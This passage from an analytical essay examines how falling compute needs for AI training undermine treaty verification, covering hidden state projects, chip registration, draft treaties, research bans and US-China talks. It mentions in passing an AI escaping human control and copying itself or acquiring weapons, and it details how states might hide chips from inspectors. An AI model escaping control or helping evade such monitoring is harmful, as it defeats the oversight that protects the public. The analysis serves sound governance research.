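| *a* = 6, *h* = 1.6 | 1.3 years | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |

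The values of *a* are all within the range of published estimates. The 1.34 comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which found that the leading machines' work per watt grew by that factor each year, almost entirely because of better chips. The 1.6 is a deliberately fast case.

The starting size has a modest effect because the formula uses its logarithm. If *a* is 3, a run twenty times as large takes only 2.7 years longer to shrink below the limit. If the violator can wait a year for the result instead of 100 days, the run falls below the limit only 1.2 years sooner. The detection limit has a similar effect. If a state could conceal a site of 100 megawatts, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would fit under the limit after about seven months.

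The rates matter far more. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears at the start of 2028 in a run of 10^28 FLOP. Recent growth would produce a run of that size slightly earlier. By the start of 2035, a repeat of that run would need 220 megawatts in the slowest case in the table, and verifiers could still find it. With *a* = 3 and *h* = 1, it would need 1.7 megawatts, about as much as a large supermarket or a small factory might use. In the fastest case, it would need 500 watts, less than an H100 uses today.

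### What a violator's chips can do

For a violator, *h* may well be 1. New chips improve each year, but if verifiers track every one from the factory, a violator can use only the chips it hid before the agreement began, and those don't get more efficient.

In that case the number of chips is a tighter constraint than the power supply, and the same formula works with chips in place of megawatts. A run of 10^28 FLOP needs about 2.9 million H100s for 100 days. A violator with 10,000 of them would have to wait 5.2 years at *a* = 3. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, the wait would rise to only 5.7 years, because efficiency would still triple each year.

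A state that can smuggle new chips or make its own has an *h* above 1, though perhaps still below that of lawful buyers. A violator's *h* therefore depends partly on how well chip tracking works.

### Why constant rates are doubtful

Extending the fastest rate for seven years implies that a 2028 frontier model could be trained on less than one of today's chips, which is reason enough not to extend rates that fast for so long. Extending the slower rates that far is also questionable.

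Researchers measured *a* while developers were free to run ever larger experiments and publish what they learned. An agreement would restrict those experiments and might restrict publication, which should slow progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains grow with the size of the run, a violator who keeps runs small gets less than the average gain from each new method.

Progress could also speed up. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo, whose group wrote the Plan A scenario, gave a median estimate that AI will take over AI research entirely by the end of 2028 if nothing intervenes. If he is right about the trend and an agreement comes late, *a* could briefly be far above any value in the table.

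A smooth rate of progress doesn't account for single large discoveries. A new method that cut the compute needed a thousandfold would save a violator 6.3 years of ordinary progress at *a* = 3. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic of Plan A expects researchers to find and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another participant replied that about 90% of past progress depended on large amounts of compute. That is a reason to expect the next big gain to favour large developers too, but it doesn't rule out an exception, and a single one would be enough to let a violator train on modest hardware.

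Verifiers may also improve. If their detection limit falls by a factor *d* each year, the denominator becomes ln(*a* × *h* ÷ *d*). With *a* = 3, *h* = 1 and *d* = 1.5, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 4.2 years to fall below the limit instead of 2.7. If the limit fell as fast as the runs shrank, they would stay detectable, but nobody has shown that detection can improve threefold every year.

The largest AI training runs can't keep growing at their current pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, up from about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Another five years at that pace would bring a single site to about 230 gigawatts. Long before then, developers would have to slow down or spread their largest runs over many sites. The largest runs of the mid-2030s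 would still need enormous amounts of power, so even much slower growth wouldn't make them hard to find.

### Plan A's hidden project

The formula describes a single run, but a scenario can follow a secret project over many years while everyone else keeps working. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* does this for an agreement between the United States and China, which it calls Plan A. The group recommends the plan, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

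In the scenario, both countries move nearly all AI chips into data centers that the other can audit, and then raise a shared limit on AI capability. They pause in the mid-2030s, when their AI systems match top human experts. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In one branch of the scenario, China cheats by running a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

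Other figures connected with the plan are larger. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, the group thinks the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 3 million H100-equivalents untraced in 2029. Commenters on *Additional research for Plan A* discuss a median estimate of 1.5 million for a Chinese diversion, and the group replied that this figure doesn't allow for detection. Estimates of the most important input therefore span a sixfold range, but they don't necessarily conflict, because a state wouldn't get every untraced chip and might lose some of those it got.

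Estimates of chip smuggling offer a rough check on the scenario's hidden project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The hidden project is smaller, even though it is set three years later, in a much larger world market. Many of the smuggled chips are in ordinary commercial use and would be traceable under an agreement, so 500,000 is not implausibly low, but it depends on verifiers doing their work well.

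A project of this size would also be hard to house. On H100s it would draw about 650 megawatts, more than twice the 300 or so that Colossus 1 needed in March 2025, though newer chips would need less. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the project would need at least five sites of that size. The group thinks such a project would very likely be found, but it is less sure of this than it is about 2040. By then, in the scenario, both countries are very confident that no hidden project exists because they have lie detectors and better ways to monitor AI systems, though these may not be invented on schedule.

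### Why the hidden project is slow

Alexander reports that the hidden project would need more than a decade to produce an AI that could give China a decisive advantage. This baffled one reader because, in the scenario, the agreement takes full effect about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. The hidden project seems to need fourteen years, until about 2044, to do that remaining year of work.

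The group answers that compute drives progress and the hidden project has very little. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, 200 times as many as the project has. If the speed of research were proportional to compute, the last year of work would take the project 200 years. If it grew only with the square root of compute, that work would take about 14 years, which happens to match the reader's date.

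The square-root assumption only illustrates how much the timeline depends on the number of hidden chips. Under it, a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would take about eight years, and one with 3 million a little under six. Either would finish before 2040. The claim that a secret project needs more than a decade is therefore no more reliable than the estimate of how many chips it can hide.

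The hidden project could also learn from lawful developers' research. Plan A would require AI companies to publish nearly all of it so that outsiders can check it for safety. To limit the benefit to a secret project, lawful developers would improve their systems mainly by using more compute, which a violator can't copy from a paper. In the formula, this is meant to keep *a* low while letting the size of lawful runs grow.

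If that works, it would add many years. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take 9.6 years to fit into a container at *a* = 3 but 26 years at *a* = 1.5. Astral Codex Ten gives the plan until "a few decades are up" to achieve its aims, because it expects academic-grade hardware to be enough to train a dangerous AI only after that. This timeline roughly matches the case where *a* = 1.5. At the threefold rate that Scher and Thiergart use, academic-grade hardware could be enough before 2040.

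### Being ahead, or being able to do it at all

The hidden project is large by the standards of the draft treaties. With 500,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the most permissive plans, in 58 days, and a run of 10^28 FLOP in 19 months. Plan A can tolerate this because the group judges the project by how far it is behind everyone else.

This makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead, because a state that wants to overpower its rivals needs better AI than they have, or much more of it. As long as lawful developers keep improving, the hidden project falls further behind them each year even though its models get better. Kokotajlo makes this argument in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, where he estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that states could declare. On this view, the trend in large,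 visible training runs matters most to verifiers.

The argument depends on lawful developers continuing to advance. The group has also considered a much stricter policy, in which states dismantle the chip industry and AI development stops. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, but it might gain a lot under the stricter policy, because it could spend years improving its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold while other developers made no progress. At *a* = 3, a hundredfold improvement takes 4.2 years. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a marginal lead can bring large rewards in contests where only the winner benefits. A violator who slightly exceeded a fixed limit might therefore gain far more than the difference in capability suggests.

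Other dangers don't depend on who is ahead. A model that can guide a small group through making a pandemic virus is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. So is an AI that escapes human control, if it can then copy itself or acquire weapons. For such capabilities, the decline in the compute needed to reach them matters more, whatever the leading developers do.

Alexander accepts that once academic-grade hardware can produce a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make deals, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. He defends Plan A by arguing that it should reach its goals before then.

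A participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* considered a case in which both governments know of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, and each could use it without the other noticing. Verification would then protect neither of them. The agreement would hold only if each side feared the technology enough to refrain even when it could cheat undetected, which requires much stronger conviction than signing a deal that the other side can check.

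The risk of secret training on consumer devices depends on whether the concern is frontier models or models of a fixed capability. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that training one of today's frontier models on ordinary phones and computers would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world. No government could recruit that many in secret, so the risk for frontier models is negligible. But if the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year (*a* = 3), repeating today's model in five years would take only 0.02 to 0.04% of those devices, even if the devices themselves didn't improve. The machines in a large state's own offices might then be enough, although linking so many slow devices would still be very inefficient.

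Each view fits some capabilities, because different capabilities are dangerous for different reasons. Military and economic power mostly fit the first view. Biological weapons mostly fit the second, and may need far less compute than general models. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. Monitoring in the strictest draft starts at 100 times that amount, so no threshold for general models would catch such a system.

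### Experiments and copies

AI projects also use compute outside the final training run. Developers first run many experiments to find out which methods work, and a finished model uses compute each time someone uses it. If a dangerous project needs much more compute in total than its final run does, the decline in compute needed for final runs looks less alarming.

The compute needed for experiments is the strongest support for the first view. If a frontier developer needs ten times as much compute for experiments as for the final run, then counting the experiments would mean that a project becomes small enough to hide about two years later at *a* = 3, and nearly six years later at *a* = 1.5. This is an obstacle for a secret project trying to invent something new, and it helps explain why the AI Futures Project expects such a project to be slow.

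The need for experiments is a much smaller obstacle for a project that repeats what others have done, because a developer who knows which methods worked can skip most of the failures. Experiments are also easier to hide than a final run of the same total size, because they can be done one after another or at separate sites without a fast connection. They increase the number of chip-hours a violator needs, but not necessarily the size of its largest building.

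Running many copies is harder with a small compute budget. One commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that simulating a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, about what one H100 can do at 16-bit precision. By that measure, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the median estimate could run at least 1.5 million brains. The commenter worries that a secret project could use them to do decades of learning in months. But the brain figure is a guess, and by the same measure the lawful side could run 200 million brains.

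The hidden project in the scenario would therefore have enough AI copies to do serious research, but far fewer than its rivals. A violator with 290 H100s, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, would have a few hundred copies. That might be plenty for a single attack on a power grid or for designing a pathogen, but it would hardly be enough to outproduce a country. A shortage of compute for running copies thus limits dangers that need mass labour, but does little about those that need only one good set of instructions.

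By the same reasoning, Plan A has a weakness. Its lawful data centers keep growing throughout the pause, so by the mid-2030s the world has far more compute than when the agreement began. Tom Davidson, one of the plan's critics, calls this extra capacity "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect it to a race if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo admits in the interview that the race could then run on ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He proposes that states agree to destroy the new data centers if the deal fails, but they might be least willing to do so then.

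A contributor to the scenario prefers a version that limits the supply of chips and lets algorithms advance. He guesses this would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project concedes in a research post that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than limiting algorithms. But the compute needed for a dangerous run would fall faster under this version, because lawful developers who can't get more chips have a strong incentive to look for better methods. A state with a few thousand hidden chips could then use those methods.

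### Defences built with stronger models

Even if a capability spreads, leading AI companies may be able to protect others from it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a company with a stronger model could search widely used software for flaws and have them repaired before attackers with weaker models find them. It could also use its larger supply of chips to run more copies of its model for defence than an attacker could run. This second approach would work even at a performance ceiling, where the defender's model is no better than the attacker's.

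If such defences succeed, a capability that was dangerous when it first appeared may be harmless by the time the training run that produces it fits in a small building. The projection table then shows how long defenders have to prepare. With *a* = 3, they have 2.7 years before a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs less than 10 megawatts, and 6.9 years before it fits in a container. This could be long enough for software, since companies can distribute a fix within days, although many owners of old equipment never install it.

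Defence is harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. A cure also has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. They expect the balance between attack and defence to vary between technologies and want governments to intervene early where attackers have the advantage. For those capabilities, a stronger lawful model adds little safety, and preventing the small training runs matters most.

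Defenders also have less time than the table shows, because they can't start until someone recognises the danger. Developers don't always notice everything a new model can do, and Pilz and colleagues expect some dangerous abilities to be discovered only after a model is in wide use. If that takes a year, a 2.7-year lead shrinks to 1.7 years. In the fastest case, where the lead is 1.3 years, defenders would have less than four months.

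## How draft agreements deal with a falling threshold

As training methods improve, a fixed limit on training runs allows increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, inspectors must monitor clusters a third as large each year to get the same protection. In response, their draft treaty lets an international body lower the limits, requires states to gather their chips into inspected sites at the start, and bans some AI research to slow the fall in the compute needed.

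### Who can lower the limits

The draft creates a technical body to run the agreement and an Executive Council to oversee it. At first the council's two members are the United States and China. The head of the technical body can propose lower limits on training runs and unmonitored clusters, and a wider ban on research. In an emergency the head can impose these changes immediately, but they expire after 30 days unless the council approves them. Because the council decides by consensus, either country could make an emergency change lapse by withholding approval.

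The technical body would judge whether the limits are out of date by testing models that developers had trained lawfully. Developers would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, along with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The tests would show what a given amount of compute can achieve with approved methods, but not with a better method that a violator had found in secret, so the limits could be too high without the body knowing.

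The members would also hold a review conference every three years. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold between conferences, or a thousandfold at a rate of tenfold a year. Most changes would therefore have to be made through the faster procedure, which either country can block. Each would have some reason to block one, since a lower limit immediately restricts its own companies.

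Negotiators could write yearly reductions into the treaty, so that the threshold would fall unless both countries agreed to stop it. They would then have to choose the rate in advance, although estimates of how fast the threshold needs to fall differ widely.

### What a lower limit would catch

If the ban's threshold started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 as the starting point for monitoring partly because hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Three H100s can complete a 10^22 FLOP run in 100 days, so by then the ban would apply to university groups and small companies.

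According to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, one advantage of compute thresholds is that they can spare small companies, universities and individual researchers. That advantage gradually disappears as the threshold falls. The draft lets the technical body exempt safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which would protect some of these users. But inspectors would then have to check that exempt projects were what their developers claimed.

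The limit on unmonitored clusters would reach everyday hardware even sooner, falling at the same rate from 16 H100-equivalents to one in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters to become quite difficult to find below 100 chips and consider 16 a challenge. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers if the trend continued until those became dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to try.

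A lower limit would also require more inspections than the draft allows. A country can request a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. The draft permits at most 20 of these per country each year. If a search for small sites produced 500 false alarms in one country, inspectors would need 25 years to visit them all. The council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites.

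*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for closing off smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI and building powerful tools instead. It proposes caps on compute as well as legal liability, which could cover some models that are too small to ban. Exemptions from the stricter liability rules would include models that use at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow, and AI that is weak or has a narrow purpose. The compute exemption would go out of date as methods improved, but the other two wouldn't, because they depend on what a model can do. Liability might deter a company, but it would do little to stop a government that trains the model itself.

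### Gathering chips while they are still harmless

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored sites. Large data centers could stay where they are. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared sites, but their owners would keep them and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could also buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

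Gathering chips early helps because they stay on the register when the threshold falls. Inspectors can then apply stricter rules to chips they already monitor, without having to search for them.

The draft's main text gives states 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. An appendix sets a slower schedule that allows two years for the smallest clusters. The table compares that schedule with the time each cluster would need for a run of 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. The last column shows how long each cluster would need to reach the same capability after two more years of threefold progress.

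| H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time for the same capability two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 31 hours |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 13 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 81 days |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline comes at about the time the cluster could finish a forbidden run. If states adopted the same schedule two years later, a cluster of 100 chips could reach the same capability almost three months before its deadline. To keep the same protection, states would have to find small clusters much faster, although these are the hardest to find.

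This depends on states declaring the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to suspect the other of hiding some, and they admit that a staged schedule gives states more opportunity to do so. They rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers searching for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but of no help for clusters of 100. For clusters of 16, the methods they still rate as very useful are mandatory reports, sales records, whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market. Mandatory reports are weak evidence against a cheating state, because the state itself supplies them. To hide a few hundred chips, it would mainly have to falsify records and make sure nobody talked.

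The other proposals handle old chips differently. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues includes satellite, aerial and power monitoring to find hidden sites, while the plans by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no such measures. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine technical controls on chips, including a licence in the chip's own software, with systems for tracing chips and a regulator with the authority to enforce a pause. Aguirre would license developers and include a way to switch chips off.

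Controls inside chips suit a falling threshold because a regulator can tighten the conditions of a licence without moving any hardware. But chips already in use generally lack these controls, and a state won't voluntarily add them to chips it is hiding. A plan that relies on new controls therefore still needs a search for existing chips.

### Banning research on better methods

Lower limits and registered chips help verifiers keep up with the fall in required compute, while restrictions on research are meant to slow that fall. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the restrictions cover research on new training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would permit some of this work under monitoring and prohibit the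 rest. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think an agreement would eventually fail without such restrictions. Unlike gradual progress, a sudden advance might give verifiers no warning. They cite an estimate that a single advance, the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

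Scher and colleagues hope to verify the ban mainly by tracking people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview these staff, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop an alternative to current methods without being noticed.

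Inspectors could also check declared training runs for the results of illegal research. Developers would be allowed to use only approved methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of a violation. This would work against a careless company but not against a secret project that never declares its runs.

Tracking researchers also relies on humans doing the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing AI systems were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research substantially by themselves, though later models may have made that judgement out of date. They warn that once AI can automate much of AI development, an agreement would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive checks.

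The harm to science depends on which research the technical body restricts. The draft allows research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it doesn't advance AI's general abilities, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether it will. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a system for translating text, and a regulator at the time might well have treated it as research on a specific application. To catch the next such advance, the technical body would have to restrict a lot of research that turns out to be harmless.

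The precedents are only partly encouraging. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Those guidelines left most of biology alone, but restricting work on training methods would affect a large part of AI research. American law makes some nuclear information secret from the moment it is created, even if a private company creates it. Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The government tried to stop a publication about the hydrogen bomb in 1979 but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

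### How much compute a new method takes

Limits on compute might by themselves slow research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how much compute past advances had used. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty.

He listed 36 advances in pre-training that contributed to two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the speed of the hardware. A quarter of the advances took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and so didn't require a full training run. Some of these still needed many chips at once.

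By Barnett's count, a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the advances, and so would a cap of eight H100s. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s at 40% utilisation could do in three and a half hours.

The draft treaty is more permissive than either cap. It leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and researchers could have developed around half of the advances on clusters that small. Its FLOP limits also apply to individual training runs, so a researcher could do hundreds of small runs without coming near them. Barnett instead added up the compute used in whole series of experiments.

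Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, but losing half of the advances would still matter to verifiers. If every advance contributed equally and researchers found no substitutes, the compute needed would fall 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, and a hundredfold fall would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2. Both assumptions are doubtful. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to use their compute more carefully, stop failing experiments sooner and look for advances that take less compute to develop.

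Caps could have more effect in the future. For advances that took a measurable amount of compute, the total compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold a year. If those trends continue to 2028, a typical advance will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. These estimates may be higher than what researchers will need, because researchers tend to use more compute when they have more of it.

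### Advances that need a large run

The strongest objection to Barnett's count is that inventing a method takes less compute than showing it works in a large model. He counted only the paper that introduced each advance, and he acknowledges that later tests at full scale may often take much more compute. The count also leaves out failed experiments, research that developers kept secret and all advances in post-training.

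The transformer's advantage was already about eightfold in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, so a researcher with a few chips would have noticed it. But if a method saves 10% in a small run and 90% in a large one, a researcher limited to small runs might discard it.

Counting advances also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the two biggest in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The original transformer experiments would have fitted easily under a strict cap. But a cap might have delayed finding the right balance, because developers have to compare runs over a wide range of sizes to find it.

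The need for experiments, including large tests, is less of an obstacle to a violator who copies methods that companies have already proven. Even new methods don't always need a very large test. A project planning a run of 10^24 FLOP could test them at 10^22 FLOP, using 30 H100s for ten days. A treaty aimed at fixed capabilities therefore couldn't safely rely on compute limits to stop the threshold from falling.

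### Where the United States and China stand

Any of these rules would need the support of the US and Chinese governments, whose talks are at a much earlier stage. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries announced a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi met in September 2026, and that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements. The American statement calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it "AI", but both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

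In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi again.

The two leaders met there on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese government's news agency said Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement. Neither article mentions a separate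 session of the dialogue or a commitment on training compute, chip counts or inspections.

Other signals were less favourable to a treaty. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said it needed careful watching. Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions limit China's stock of chips but also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide where their chips came from, which would make an honest declaration harder later.

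Scher and colleagues outline steps toward their treaty, starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels, which is roughly what the two governments are now discussing. The countries would then confidentially share the locations and capacity of the data centers that run their largest AI systems, and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. Exchanging data center locations early would help even if the limits took years to agree, because inspectors would have fewer sites left to find when the rules took effect.
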